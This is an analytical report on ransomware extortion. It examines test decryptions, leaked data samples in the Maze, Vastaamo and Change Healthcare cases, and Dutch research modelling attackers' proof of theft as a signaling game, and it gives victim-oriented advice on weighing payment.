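A 10-megabyte limit on test files would be high enough to expose VECT if the victim sent a large enough file. A 1-megabyte spreadsheet, for example, would come back damaged. The damage might not be obvious, because Check Point Research found that VECT encrypts only stretches of at most 32 kilobytes each in a large file and leaves the rest alone. A 6-gigabyte database would lose only three stretches, or 96 kilobytes, but might still be useless, because many file formats keep the information needed to read the rest at the very beginning, where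 the first lost stretch is. To judge a test, the victim has to open the returned file and use it, and preferably compare it with an older clean copy.

The kind of machine the test files come from also matters. The fault that damaged Nitrogen's key was in the version of its malware for ESXi servers, so a test on documents from an office computer could succeed while every virtual server was unrecoverable. Coveware advises victims to examine files from ESXi servers together with the malware that encrypted them.

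A victim who can send only three files can therefore do better than choosing at random. One file might come from a virtual server and another from an office computer, each in a different format and as close to the size limit as possible. If the attacker objects that a file is too valuable, the victim can offer a worthless one of the same type and size from the same machine. This would answer the Royal Mail negotiator's question without solving Royal Mail's problem.

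### What happened to those who paid

In the study by Meurs and colleagues, 119 of the 481 victims paid. Three of them (2.5%) never received a key, and another eight (6.7%) received one that was late, unusable at first, or only partly effective. The other 108 (about 91%) had no recorded problem getting or using a key.

Information Age's small sample is consistent with this. Five of its 12 victims paid, and four of them apparently got their files back. One had first complained that too much of the material was unrecoverable, and LockBit's agent provided technical help.

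These figures from Meurs and colleagues are shares of victims, while the 20% in the calculation above is a share of one victim's files, so they can't be compared directly. The figures are also probably too low. Meurs and colleagues call them likely lower bounds because records of what happened after an attack are incomplete. Victims whose test failed may also be missing from the 119, since they would have had a good reason not to pay. The "no key" group has only three victims, so chance alone leaves a wide range, from about 0.5% to 7%.

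The study didn't measure how well test decryptions predicted the result, but the cases it describes give some idea of which failures a test could have caught.

Some keys decrypted only certain types of file, which a test on several types might have revealed before payment. Other decryptors restored the files but left the computers unable to start, a problem that tests on individual files cannot reveal. In 2020, a manufacturer paid about €22,000 but received only one of the three keys it needed. Test files from different machines might have shown that the attacker had all three keys, but not that it would withhold two. The company got the other two without paying more by pointing out how much withholding them would damage the attacker's reputation.

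A test also can't predict delays. One service company paid about €300,000 after a two-hour negotiation, waited two more days for a working key, and was down for nine days in total. In the three cases where no key arrived, the attackers broke off contact as soon as they had the money, though they might have passed any test beforehand.

Nine of the 119 victims (7.6%) faced a new demand after paying. One company, which had no backups, paid €10,000, but the attacker considered this the price for a single server and wanted about €1.3 million for the rest. The company refused and spent between €2.5 million and €3.5 million on recovery.

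## Samples published by Maze, the Vastaamo extortionist and RansomHub (2019 to 2024)

Royal Mail managed without LockBit's decryptor, but it couldn't stop LockBit from publishing its files. Victims had learned to expect this by 2023, but had much less reason to before November 2019. Lawrence Abrams, the founder of the security news site BleepingComputer, told KrebsOnSecurity (2019) that ransomware groups had threatened for years to release stolen data but "never actually carried out their threats". He said it was a well-known secret that they looked through victims' files and often copied them before encrypting anything.

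### Allied Universal

One Friday evening that November, Abrams received an email from an address he recognised as belonging to the Maze ransomware group, according to MalwareTips, which reposted the opening of his article. Maze had attacked Allied Universal, a large American security staffing firm, encrypting its computers, stealing sensitive files and demanding $2.3 million. When the deadline passed without payment, Maze published almost 700 megabytes of the files. It said these were only 10% of what it had stolen and threatened to release the rest.

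OODA Loop's *Allied Universal Breached by Maze Ransomware, Stolen Data Leaked* called the Allied Universal breach one of the few cases in which a victim refused to pay and the data then appeared online. On 2 December 2019, New Jersey's state cybersecurity centre (NJCCIC) issued a notice, *Allied Universal Security Staffing Firm*, which still described threats to leak stolen data as not credible in most cases but urged organisations to consider revising their incident response plans.

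The old scepticism had some logic, because publishing a company's files takes work and earns nothing from a company that has already decided not to pay. An attacker who wanted only Allied Universal's money had little reason to publish. But Maze's next victims could now see what had happened to a company that refused, so the 700 megabytes may have been more useful to Maze in later negotiations than in this one.

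A simple model shows what changed. Suppose that publication would do a victim harm worth *L*. The data comes out with probability *q* if the victim refuses to pay, and with probability *r* even if the victim pays the price *C*. Leaving aside the encrypted files, a victim who refuses expects to lose *qL*, and one who pays expects to lose *C* + *rL*. Paying is the smaller loss only if

*C* < (*q* − *r*)*L*.

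As long as victims thought *q* was close to zero, the threat to publish gave them almost no reason to pay, however damaging the files were. A single leak showed that *q* wasn't zero, though it couldn't show how often Maze would publish.

### Leak sites

In mid-December Maze set up a public website naming eight companies that had declined to pay. KrebsOnSecurity found that each entry gave the date of infection, several stolen documents, the claimed volume of stolen data in gigabytes, and the names and network addresses of infected servers. It also confirmed that at least one of the eight had recently suffered a Maze attack that the news media hadn't reported. A few days earlier, the people behind REvil, another large ransomware operation, had announced on a criminal forum that they also planned to use stolen files as leverage.

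Other groups soon copied the idea. Sophos' *Maze ransomware* reports that DoppelPaymer and Clop began releasing data too, and that LockBit added the threat to its ransom note. Maze sought more attention than most and even posted "press releases". Its site carried samples from recent victims, along with "full dumps" from some companies that had failed to negotiate a payment. A new victim could see there what Maze had taken from them and what it might publish if they didn't pay.

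A leak site gives a group a one-sided public record. Anyone could check that Maze published data from companies that it said had refused to pay. Maze also assured its "clients" that it deleted stolen data after payment, but outsiders couldn't check that. In the model, the site provides good evidence about *q* but very little about *r*.

Maze was more careful with its other proof, test decryption. It offered to decrypt three files for free on a separate site for victims, but Sophos notes that the site accepted only images, so victims could not use it to recover critical data.

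### What the sample left open

Publishing a company's genuine internal files proves that the attacker has those files. Allied Universal could compare the 700 megabytes with its originals, but it had only Maze's claim that the other 90% existed.

Maze described the 700 megabytes it published as 10% of what it had taken, which implies a total of about 7 gigabytes. But Maze would have had every reason to make the same claim if it had taken only the 700 megabytes, and the victim would have seen the same thing. A sample shows that an attacker holds some data, but it doesn't verify the claimed total, because an attacker with no more files can claim any total.

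A victim can sometimes check the claimed total against its own network logs. The claim becomes more plausible if the logs show that about 7 gigabytes went to an unfamiliar address during the intrusion, and much less plausible if complete logs show less than 1 gigabyte. Many victims don't have such logs. The volume of data is also a poor guide to the harm, since a few megabytes of medical notes can do more damage than a terabyte of marketing videos.

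The attacker also chooses the sample and has reason to pick files that look alarming, so the unseen files may be less sensitive. Some attackers have addressed this doubt by letting the victim choose the sample. Others show only a list of file names to avoid giving away any contents.

### A hundred records a day

The next case involved samples about psychotherapy patients, who had no say in whether anyone paid. Their provider, Vastaamo, operated throughout Finland. The most detailed account of the attack is the trial judgment by the district court of Länsi-Uusimaa (Länsi-Uudenmaan käräjäoikeus), *Tuomio R 23/3965* (2024). In November 2018 an intruder copied the company's patient database over a connection that lasted less than four minutes. Vastaamo found out only on 28 September 2020, when its chief executive and two system architects received an email from someone who claimed to have the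 copy.

Two days later the sender demanded 40 bitcoin, then worth about €366,000, in return for not publishing patients' data. Vastaamo refused and went to the police the same day, and Finland's National Bureau of Investigation took over the correspondence. On 7 October the extortionist sent tables from the database and some patients' records, which matched the company's own.

This was already very strong proof of possession, and it didn't reduce the extortionist's leverage, because the company had these records and the threat was to show them to everyone else. But a private sample couldn't show that the extortionist was prepared to publish.

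On 21 October someone calling themselves ransom_man announced on a forum that they had the database. The forum was on Tor, a network that hides the location of its users and websites. The same day they put 100 patients' records on a Tor site and promised to publish 100 more every day until Vastaamo paid. Another 100 followed on 22 October.

The database covered about 33,000 people, so publishing it all at this rate would have taken 330 days. After two days the extortionist had shown that the threat was serious and could still withhold more than 99% of the records. The 200 people already exposed had been harmed, and if Vastaamo had paid on the third day, it could at best have protected the others.

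Taking down a public sample doesn't reverse the exposure, because anyone may have kept a copy. Maze withdrew data stolen from the city of Pensacola after a shooting at the local naval air station. The withdrawal may have limited the damage, but it couldn't remove copies people had already downloaded.

### The wrong archive

The third batch went online at about 02:00 UTC on 23 October, in an archive called vastaamo.tar. The extortionist had scheduled a program to prepare an archive of 100 records but made a mistake, and the archive instead contained the entire home directory of the administrator account on the server used for the extortion, including the complete patient database.

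The archive was available for at most 1 hour and 41 minutes before the server, whose disk was full, stopped responding. The police downloaded about 1.2 gigabytes in 85 minutes, and a cybersecurity company downloaded about 2.1 gigabytes in 58 minutes. Both obtained some of the patient data, but neither reached the file containing the complete database. To reach it in time, someone would have needed to download at least twice as fast as the company. An expert on Tor testified that both download speeds were good for that network.

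The court went into this much detail because, if a stranger could have taken the whole database from the archive, that stranger could also have sent the ransom emails that followed. On 24 October nearly 28,000 of Vastaamo's customers received an email demanding €200 in bitcoin within a day, or €500 within three days, to keep their records off the internet.

The mailing list helped to identify who sent the emails. The extortionist had earlier converted the database into a separate text file for each patient, but a few customers had no file because they shared a name with someone else. The emails reached five addresses belonging to such customers. The sender must therefore have had the database itself, and the court found it very probable that only the original extortionist had it.

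In the court's chronology, all three releases came before the emails to patients, whereas The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach* describes the records as appearing online after many victims refused to pay. The extortionist was asking patients to pay for the secrecy of records that had just been open to anyone who found the site. The releases had raised *r* in the model, so paying was worth less to every patient, even if the extortionist meant to keep the promise. Twenty people paid, for a total of between €4,000 and €10,000 if they sent the amounts demanded.

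### Clues about the sender

From the administrator's home directory, the police also identified the cryptographic key that someone had used to log in to the server and a London internet address from which someone had connected to it. They traced the key to a rented machine in Finland, had it disconnected from the network the same day, and from there found a group of servers.

The extortionist realised that the archive might be incriminating and searched it for the name "ryan". Aleksanteri Kivimäki, a Finn previously convicted of similar computer crime, was known to many acquaintances as Ryan. He had been living in the London flat with that internet address. The extortionist then copied the main server to another machine and wiped the original before the police seized it. But in July 2022 German police seized the other machine, and the copy on it contained a history of the commands used in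 the extortion.

Some of the evidence came from earlier messages. On 30 September 2020 the extortionist had told Vastaamo the network address from which they had downloaded the database, and police later found a file with the same address on the extortion server. The extortionist also had to supply a bitcoin address to get paid. The police sent 0.1 bitcoin (about €900) to it and followed the money through several conversions. Their analyst concluded that it had reached Kivimäki's bank account. A defence expert considered this possible but uncertain. The district court found it highly likely.

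Kivimäki denied the crimes and said that several people had shared the servers and keys. The court held that no single piece of evidence proved his guilt, but that the evidence as a whole did. The technical investigation began with the faulty archive, which he would have had no reason to create if he had kept his samples private. His promise of a new batch every day may have increased the risk of such a mistake, since it gave him a reason to automate the releases.

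In April 2024 the district court sentenced the Vastaamo extortionist, Aleksanteri Kivimäki, to 6 years and 3 months in prison. The convictions included 9,231 counts of aggravated dissemination of private information, 20,745 of attempted aggravated extortion and 20 of completed aggravated extortion. The appeal court released him in September 2025 while it considered the case, then increased the sentence to 6 years and 11 months in February 2026. Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court refused him leave to appeal on 13 July 2026, which made the sentence final. Police have issued a wanted notice, and his lawyer believes he is abroad.

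Police also investigated a second suspect, accused of assisting in the Vastaamo crimes. That case has gone to prosecutors, according to *Vastaamo Case from the Victim Perspective*, a page by RIKU, Finland's victim support service. A court had convicted Vastaamo's former chief executive of a data protection offence, but the Helsinki Court of Appeal acquitted him in December 2025 (Hård af Segerstad, *From GDPR Compliance Failure to Criminal Offence*, 2026).

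### How much to release

An extortionist who publishes samples faces a dilemma. Each release makes the threat more believable, but it also leaves less to withhold. If the releases so far account for a share *s* of the total harm, the most that a victim should pay to protect the rest is

(*q* − *r*)(1 − *s*)*L*.

The table shows how the maximum might change as the attacker publishes more, assuming that full publication would do the victim $1 million of harm and that *r* is 10%. The values of *q* are invented but follow a plausible pattern, in which the first release changes the victim's mind a lot and later ones add little.

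| Share of the harm already done | Victim's estimate of *q* | Most the victim should pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $100,000 |
| 10% | 70% | $540,000 |
| 20% | 80% | $560,000 |
| 30% | 85% | $525,000 |
| 50% | 90% | $400,000 |

The first sample is by far the most valuable to the attacker. By the third, the victim is already fairly sure that the attacker will publish, and each further release mostly reduces what the victim can still pay to keep private. Once everything is out, the victim has no reason to pay to prevent publication. Kivimäki's mistake removed most of Vastaamo's reason to pay in one night, and he began extorting its patients the next day.

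A leak site partly solves this problem for the attacker. A victim who can look up what happened to eight other companies may start with an estimate of 70% before the attacker has published any of the victim's files. Vastaamo's extortionist was using a new name with no such track record, and could build one only by publishing the files of Vastaamo's own patients.

The formula implies that victims should leave published data out of the decision to pay. Paying can't undo the harm from a published sample, though a shocking one makes it tempting to pay. The decision should depend on how much data remains unpublished, whether the attacker really has it, and how much paying would reduce the chance of its release.

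### Change Healthcare's second extortionist

The table keeps *r* at 10%, which is generous to the extortionist because a victim may be paying only one of several people who hold the data.

Change Healthcare, a technology company in the UnitedHealth Group, processes medical claims across the United States. On 21 February 2024, a ransomware attack by ALPHV, also called BlackCat, forced it to take its claims systems offline. ALPHV worked through affiliates, as LockBit did. On 3 March, an affiliate using the name Notchy complained on a criminal forum that Change Healthcare had paid $22 million for a decryption key and to prevent the publication of 4 terabytes of data, and that ALPHV had kept all the money. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reports that ALPHV's affiliates normally earned between 60% and 90% of a ransom, which would have been $13 million to $20 million in this case.

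Notchy also made clear that he still had the data, according to Dissent's *More Woes for Change Healthcare and Patients* (2024), a post on the news site DataBreaches.net. ALPHV soon disappeared, leaving a fake notice that police had seized its website. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, later told Congress that he had personally decided to pay, according to IBM's *Change Healthcare discloses USD 22M ransomware payment*.

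The company had tried to buy a decryptor and a promise to keep the stolen data secret, but ALPHV could provide only the decryptor. A decryptor works no matter how many people have the key, whereas a promise of secrecy is worth much less if even one other person has a copy of the data. ThreatDown describes the company as having nothing to show for the money, while Dissent's *Data allegedly from Change Healthcare ransomware attack raises more questions than answers* (2024) reports that ALPHV allegedly did supply a decryption key. In both accounts, criminals still had the stolen data.

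On 8 April a new group, RansomHub, announced that it was selling 4 terabytes of Change Healthcare's data, according to Recorded Future (2024). KFF Health News' *Data Stolen From Change Healthcare Ransomed In Second Attack* (2024) reports that the group gave the company 12 days to pay before it would sell to the highest bidder. RansomHub sent Wired magazine samples that appeared genuine, which Halcyon's *RansomHub Has Change Healthcare Data* describes as patient records and a contract. On 15 April it posted files on its leak site. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hackers leak Change Healthcare contracts, patient data* notes that this was the first time anyone had published data from the attack.

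UnitedHealth was investigating the claims but had no evidence of a new cyberattack, according to BenefitsPRO's *Change Healthcare’s stolen ‘private’ patient data leaked by ransomware group* (2024). This fits the simplest explanation, that Notchy had taken his copy to RansomHub. But the samples would have looked the same if ALPHV had supplied them under a new name, or if RansomHub had bought them from somebody else. The samples also couldn't confirm the total amount of data. RansomHub claimed 4 terabytes, as Notchy had, but this isn't independent confirmation if Notchy was its source.

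### Other copies

No sample can rule out other copies of the data. If an extortionist sends a video of files being deleted, it shows only the loss of one copy, and the extortionist could have made another beforehand.

Even an honest extortionist may not know how many copies of the stolen data exist. Vastaamo's patient database was open to the internet without a password from at least November 2017 until March 2019. The court had good evidence about who could have taken the database from the faulty archive, but somebody else could have copied it directly from Vastaamo during that period. Kivimäki couldn't have ruled this out, so he couldn't honestly have promised that payment would keep the records secret.

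The risk grows with each additional holder. If *n* people have the data after a payment, and each independently leaks it with probability *l*, the chance that it comes out is

*r* = 1 − (1 − *l*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *l* at 10%, the result is 10% for one holder, as in the table, 19% for two and 41% for five. For the victim in the second row, going from one holder to five would cut the maximum from $540,000 to about $260,000. A sample doesn't help the victim tell which figure applies, because it looks the same however many people have the rest of the data.

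One data holder's actions may also depend on another's. If ALPHV had given Notchy his share, he might have had less reason to look for another buyer. By paying ALPHV, the company may have left Notchy with a grievance and a valuable set of files. Affiliates are common in ransomware, so at least two parties have probably had access to a victim's data, and the victim cannot see how they will divide the money.

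Dissent reported that on 16 April RansomHub changed its listing to offer the data for sale to anyone. The listing disappeared four days later. Either a second ransom or a private sale would explain its disappearance.

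## File lists as proof of theft in Dutch cases (2019 to 2023)

RansomHub released some of Change Healthcare's data to back up its claim to have the rest. Other attackers send only a file list, which shows, as text or an image, the names and folders of the files they say they have stolen. A file list is weaker proof than a sample because an intruder can make the list without copying any files.

Some of the best evidence on how victims react comes from the Netherlands. Meurs and colleagues studied deception in double extortion by examining 452 attacks on organisations. Victims had reported 354 of them to the Dutch police, and an incident response firm, which helps victims investigate and recover, had handled the other 98. The case records covered the ransom demanded, whether the victim paid and, in some cases, the messages between the two sides.

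### Was anything stolen?

The researchers couldn't tell whether the attackers had stolen data in 50.4% of the cases, even though they could check whether anything had later appeared on a leak site, which the victims couldn't do at the time. They describe the other 49.6% as thefts, probably by mistake, because they then compare thefts with attacks in which nobody took any data.

Where the researchers felt able to judge whether data had been stolen, 37.5% of victims paid after a theft and 28.9% paid when there had been none, a difference they report as statistically significant. Both figures are above the 27.8% for all victims because theft more often remained unknown when the victim didn't pay. One of the researchers' two main ways of identifying theft was to look for published data, and attackers mostly publish the data of victims who refuse to pay. This adds refusals to the theft group,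 so the true payment rate after a theft may be higher than 37.5%.

The difference in price is much larger. After negotiation, attackers who had stolen data demanded €1.77 million on average, compared with about €135,000 for those who had not. Computer Weekly, citing Meurs's doctoral research, reports a similar pattern in victims' total losses, which averaged about €514,000 for all attacks and €2.1 million for those involving theft.

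These averages don't show that theft makes a ransom 13 times larger, because attackers charge large companies more and may also put more work into stealing from them. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues tried to separate these effects in *Ransomware Economics*, using 382 attacks, largely from the same records. Their model treats payment as two decisions, whether to pay and how much, and accounts for factors including the victim's revenue, backups and insurance.

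Among victims who paid, those whose data was stolen paid on average about 14 times as much as the others before these adjustments. After them, the ratio was 4.4 according to the regression results (5.5 in the abstract). Victim size and the other factors therefore probably explain much of the gap, but not all of it. Theft had no significant effect on whether victims paid, although the unadjusted rates were 40% for victims of theft and 25% for the others.

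*Ransomware Economics* records theft as unknown in only 13% of its cases. It counted a theft only if network logs showed unusual uploads or if published data proved to be the victim's, so it probably recorded many unclear cases as involving no theft. If some of those victims did lose data, the comparison would tend to understate the effect of theft.

Meurs and colleagues' later study of 481 attacks also found no significant effect on whether victims paid, but it found that attackers who had stolen data were more willing to negotiate and gave smaller discounts. The three studies share most of their cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

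Investigators still have trouble establishing what attackers took. *Ransomware Jaarbeeld 2025*, a review of the year by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sorts incidents by whether the attackers encrypted data, stole it or did both, and includes an "unknown" category.

None of these comparisons measures what victims believed. A company that wrongly thinks criminals have its customers' data has the same reason to pay as one that is right. We need to look at individual cases to see whether proof changes what victims believe.

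### Two victims who saw a list

Meurs and colleagues describe six cases in which the attackers claimed in their messages to have stolen data. In four of them, the attackers offered no further evidence. In one message, the attackers described in detail the fraudsters, regulators and competitors who they said would soon have the victim's information, but they didn't include any file names.

None of these four victims was confident that the theft was real. Two refused to pay. The other two paid because their backups were inadequate, so the attackers would probably have got their money without mentioning stolen data. No data from any of the four appeared on a leak site, which suggests that the victims were right to be sceptical but doesn't prove it. Two of them had paid, and police officers told the researchers that some groups publish only the data of large organisations, to build a reputation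 for attacking prominent victims.

In the fifth case, the attackers sent a list of .rar files (compressed archives). The victim had backups and didn't need a decryptor. But it concluded that the attackers had its customers' data, and it paid only to prevent publication.

The sixth victim also had backups. Its attackers promised a decryption tool, a security report, a log of the deletion and a "file tree on what we have downloaded", and were willing to accept payment in two stages. The victim went through the file list, decided that nothing on it was important and refused to pay. The attackers then published the data.

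Both lists seem to have convinced the victims that the theft was real. The second victim still didn't pay, because it could also see from the list how little it had to lose. If the attackers had only made a vague threat, the victim might have imagined something worse.

Unlike a test decryption, a file list may let a victim estimate the harm from publication before it decides whether to pay, because the victim knows what its own folders contain. It still has to take the attackers' word that they copied the contents, that the list is complete and that nobody else has the data.

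Across their cases, Meurs and colleagues found four kinds of attacker: thieves who sent proof, thieves who didn't, bluffers who had no data but claimed a theft, and attackers who had no data and made no such claim. It isn't obvious why all four exist, why a real thief would not send proof, or why anyone would believe proof that a bluffer can fake.

### A model of proof

Meurs and colleagues answer these questions with a signaling game. An attacker has encrypted a company's files and tried to steal data, and knows whether the theft succeeded. The company doesn't. The attacker decides whether to send proof, such as a file list or a few stolen files, and names a price. The company then pays or refuses, without haggling. The outcome depends on six quantities:

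- *V*, the extra loss from recovering without the attackers' key;
- *T*, the extra loss from the publication of stolen data;
- *L*, the cost of paying apart from the ransom itself, including legal fees and the moral and psychological burden;
- *α*, the chance that the theft succeeded, as the company sees it before receiving any proof;
- *k*<sub>D</sub>, the cost to a real thief of sending proof;
- *k*<sub>N</sub>, the cost to a bluffer of faking it, which is higher than *k*<sub>D</sub>.

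The last two costs are mainly time and effort that the attacker could have spent on another victim.

A company that pays a ransom *R* loses *R* + *L*. If it refuses, it loses *V*, and also *T* if the theft was real. Let *μ* be its estimate of the chance of theft after seeing what the attacker sends. Paying is the smaller loss only if

*R* < *V* + *μT* − *L*.

The attacker therefore asks for slightly less than the right-hand side. Suppose that *V* is €400,000, *T* is €300,000, *L* is €100,000 and *α* is 0.5. A company that is sure its data has been stolen will pay almost €600,000. If it is sure that nothing was stolen, it will still pay almost €300,000 to get its files back. If it has learned nothing about whether data was stolen, it will pay almost €450,000.

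### Five outcomes

In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Meurs and colleagues find five, labelled A1, A2, B1, C1 and C2. The victim can use the signal to tell thieves from bluffers in A1 and A2, but not in the other three.

In A1, only thieves send proof. They demand almost €600,000, while attackers without data demand almost €300,000. Proof is therefore worth €300,000, so a thief will send it if *k*<sub>D</sub> is below that figure, and an attacker without data won't if *k*<sub>N</sub> is above it. The company pays in either case because it also wants its files back.

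If faking is cheap, bluffers will send proof too, which leads to B1. The company learns nothing from a file list that everybody sends, so it pays at most €450,000. If a bluffer sent no list, the company would take that as a sign that he had nothing, and the price would fall to €300,000. Faking is therefore worth €150,000, and B1 requires *k*<sub>N</sub> to be lower than that. Real thieves also send proof, but the bluffs make it less valuable.

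In C1, nobody sends proof and the company pays up to €450,000. A thief who sent proof could charge €600,000, but this isn't worthwhile if sending it costs more than the extra €150,000. This is one possible reason a real thief might offer no evidence.

A2 and C2 can arise when getting the files back isn't worth the cost of paying. Suppose the company has complete backups, so *V* is zero. It won't pay an attacker who has no data, but it will pay up to €200,000 (*T* − *L*) if it sees convincing proof of theft. In A2, thieves send proof and get paid, and attackers without data get nothing. This requires *k*<sub>D</sub> to be below €200,000 and *k*<sub>N</sub> to be above it. The fifth Dutch victim resembles the company in A2, since it had backups and paid only because it believed its data had been stolen.

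Suppose *T* is also only €150,000. Without proof, the company expects publication to cost it €75,000 on average, which is less than *L*, so it refuses to pay. With proof, it would pay at most €50,000. If sending proof costs more than that, the attacker doesn't send it and the company doesn't pay, so there was no point in attacking the company. This is C2.

The table gives the general conditions.

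| Outcome | Who sends proof | Highest ransom the company pays | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only thieves | *V* + *T* − *L* with proof, *V* − *L* without | *V* > *L* and *k*<sub>D</sub> < *T* < *k*<sub>N</sub> |
| A2 | Only thieves | *V* + *T* − *L* with proof, nothing without | *V* < *L* and *k*<sub>D</sub> < *V* + *T* − *L* < *k*<sub>N</sub> |
| B1 | Thieves and bluffers | *V* + *αT* − *L* | *V* > *L* and *k*<sub>N</sub> < *αT*, or *V* < *L* and *k*<sub>N</sub> < *V* + *αT* − *L* |
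| C1 | Nobody | *V* + *αT* − *L* | *V* + *αT* > *L* and *k*<sub>D</sub> > (1 − *α*)*T* |
| C2 | Nobody | Nothing | *V* + *αT* < *L* and *k*<sub>D</sub> > *V* + *T* − *L* |

These conditions follow from the game's payoffs and differ in two places from the summary by Meurs and colleagues. Their summary requires *V* + *αT* to be greater than *L* in C2, but then the company would be willing to pay a small ransom without any proof. It also omits the separate condition for B1 when *V* is less than *L*.

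Sometimes more than one outcome is possible. In the original example, if *k*<sub>D</sub> is €200,000 and *k*<sub>N</sub> is €400,000, both A1 and C1 are stable. Which one occurs depends on what companies have come to expect. If they treat silence as normal, thieves can stay silent, but if they treat it as an admission, thieves have to send proof.

At some costs, none of the five works. Suppose proof costs a thief €20,000 and a bluffer €200,000. If only thieves sent proof, a bluffer could gain €300,000 before costs by copying them. If everyone sent it, faking would bring in only €150,000, less than it costs, and bluffers would stop. Meurs and colleagues consider only attackers who follow a fixed rule, and they find no equilibrium here. But bluffers could fake proof half the time. Two thirds of all proofs would then be genuine, and the company would pay up to €500,000 on seeing one. After costs,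 a bluffer would keep €300,000, the same as for not faking proof.

### Which outcome is most likely

Meurs and colleagues used their data to estimate which equilibrium is most common. They set *α* at 0.6 because, according to industry figures, data is stolen in around 80% of attacks, but some of it is worthless. They set *V* − *L* at about €300,000, partly because victims who refused to pay reported average losses about €275,000 higher than those who paid. This estimate is rough because companies that pay may differ in many ways from those that don't. They assumed that *T* and *L* were about equal and that *V* was twice as large.

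They also assumed that proof costs attackers fairly little, because attackers often sent it. With these values, B1 exists if *k*<sub>N</sub> is below 60% of *T*. They concluded that the most likely outcome is B1, in which attackers signal theft whether or not it happened and victims pay.

This seems plausible for file lists, because an attacker who has encrypted a company's files could already see their names. But nobody measured *k*<sub>N</sub>, and the result depends heavily on it. The data also doesn't fit B1 very well, because in B1 every attacker sends proof and every victim pays, whereas some of the Dutch thieves sent none and most victims refused. Victims pay in the model because the attacker knows exactly how much they will pay, and real attackers often don't know this.

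If B1 is roughly right, a file list alone shouldn't raise a company's estimate of the chance of theft, though the company shouldn't ignore it. The company should rely more on its own logs, and can also consider how often the group has stolen data before. In one case, the incident response firm found no trace of theft but noted that "this group is well known for exfiltrating data".

A reputation like this can partly replace proof. A group that usually steals data has a higher *α*, so in B1 it can charge more even when a theft fails. In the example, raising *α* from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the limit from €450,000 to €570,000. Groups therefore have a reason to invest in stealing data even when they can't prove a particular theft.

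### Making bluffs more expensive

According to the model, making bluffing harder could increase attackers' profits, even though it would seem to help victims. Bluffing is harder, for example, when a company has logs good enough to show that the files an attacker claims to have copied never left the network.

Suppose sending proof costs a thief €20,000, and better logging raises the cost of a fake from €100,000 to €400,000. This moves the original example from B1 to A1. The table shows the effect on the average attack, ignoring the attackers' other costs.

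| | Faking costs €100,000 (B1) | Faking costs €400,000 (A1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ransom after a real theft | €450,000 | €600,000 |
| Ransom without a theft | €450,000 | €300,000 |
| Average ransom | €450,000 | €450,000 |
| Attackers' average spending on proof | €60,000 | €10,000 |
| Attackers' average profit | €390,000 | €440,000 |

Once bluffers drop out, companies can believe the proof they receive, so a real thief can charge €150,000 more. Companies that lost no data pay €150,000 less, and the average ransom stays the same. Attackers gain overall because they no longer spend money on fakes. A smaller increase in the cost of faking, from €100,000 to €140,000, would leave attackers worse off, because bluffers would still bluff and each pay €40,000 more to do it.

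Victims lose €550,000 on average in both columns, including the €100,000 cost of paying. The average victim loses about *V* + *αT* in all five outcomes, because the attacker makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and captures nearly everything the victim could gain by paying. Real victims can bargain, and Meurs and colleagues found that attackers lowered their demands by 44% on average, so the model's estimate of how much attackers can extract is probably too high.

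Companies can still benefit from keeping good logs. In the example, good logs could save a company €150,000 if nobody has stolen its data. Monitoring can also stop a theft. Police officers told the researchers about attacks in which the copying of data alerted the victim in time to prevent both the theft and the encryption.

Meurs and colleagues recommend combining measures against bluffing with measures that make theft less likely. The latter include canary files, which set off an alarm when someone copies or moves them, and large amounts of fake data, which make it harder for a thief to get anything valuable. Cutting *α* from 0.5 to 0.2 would reduce the ransom in B1 from €450,000 to €360,000. Lowering *α* also benefits other companies, because it reflects how often thefts succeed in general.

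Victims could also demand extensive or time-consuming evidence of theft. This would reduce the profits of attackers who had really stolen data and prolong the negotiation, but Meurs and colleagues aren't sure that attackers would agree to it.

### When the attacker doesn't know what the data is worth

An attacker who steals a million files may not know whether any of them matter. The files may be in a language the attacker can't read, and often only an insider can recognise what is sensitive. Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright add this problem to the game in *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*. If the files are published, the victim now loses either a large amount *T*<sub>1</sub>, with probability *β*, or a smaller amount *T*<sub>0</sub>. The victim knows which amount it is, but the attacker knows only the probability.

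Suppose *V* is still €400,000 and *L* is still €100,000, but publication would cost the half of companies with sensitive data €500,000 and the other half €100,000. The average is still €300,000. If a thief has sent convincing proof at almost no cost, a company with sensitive data will pay up to €800,000, and one without it up to €400,000.

In the first model, the attacker knows which kind of company it is facing and collects €600,000 on average. Here it has to guess. It can ask for €400,000, which every company will pay, or €800,000, which only half will pay, so it averages €400,000 either way. Not knowing what the data is worth therefore costs the attacker a third of its income from a proven theft.

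In the general case, the higher price is better for the attacker only if

*β*(*T*<sub>1</sub> + *V* − *L*) > *T*<sub>0</sub> + *V* − *L*.

Meurs and colleagues work through three examples. Not knowing the data's value reduces the attacker's expected profit by at most 18% when only attackers who stole data send proof (a separating equilibrium), 23% when all attackers do and 20% when none do (both pooling equilibria). These percentages include attacks in which the theft failed, where the data's value matters less. For other data values, the loss can be zero.

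Victims don't always gain when the attacker loses money. If the attacker settles for €400,000, a company with sensitive data pays half of what it would have paid. If the attacker asks for €800,000, companies without sensitive data refuse and bear the cost of recovery and publication themselves, so neither side gains.

Contrary to the model's assumption, victims often don't know at first how much publication would hurt, because they don't know which files the attacker took. They can find out from a file list, as the victim did in the sixth Dutch case, so an attacker who can't judge the files takes a risk by sending one.

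Suppose that a company has complete backups, so *V* is zero, and that it thinks there is a 50% chance of theft. It doesn't know whether the stolen files would include sensitive ones, so it expects publication to cost €300,000 if there was a theft. Without proof, it will pay at most

0 + 0.5 × €300,000 − €100,000 = €50,000.

The attacker then sends a convincing list. If the files are sensitive, the limit rises to €400,000, and if they aren't, it falls to zero. An attacker who sends many such lists could earn much more on average, but half of these victims would no longer pay anything. The fifth and sixth Dutch cases look like examples of these two outcomes.

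The practical advice for victims is to keep the value of their data private. A negotiator who responds to a file list by pleading for the customer records shows the attacker that the data is valuable. Attackers can still learn about a victim from other sources. *Ransomware Economics* notes that criminals look up victims' revenue in commercial databases and may find a company's insurance policy among its files during the attack.

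## Letting victims choose the proof in the Oracle campaign (2025)

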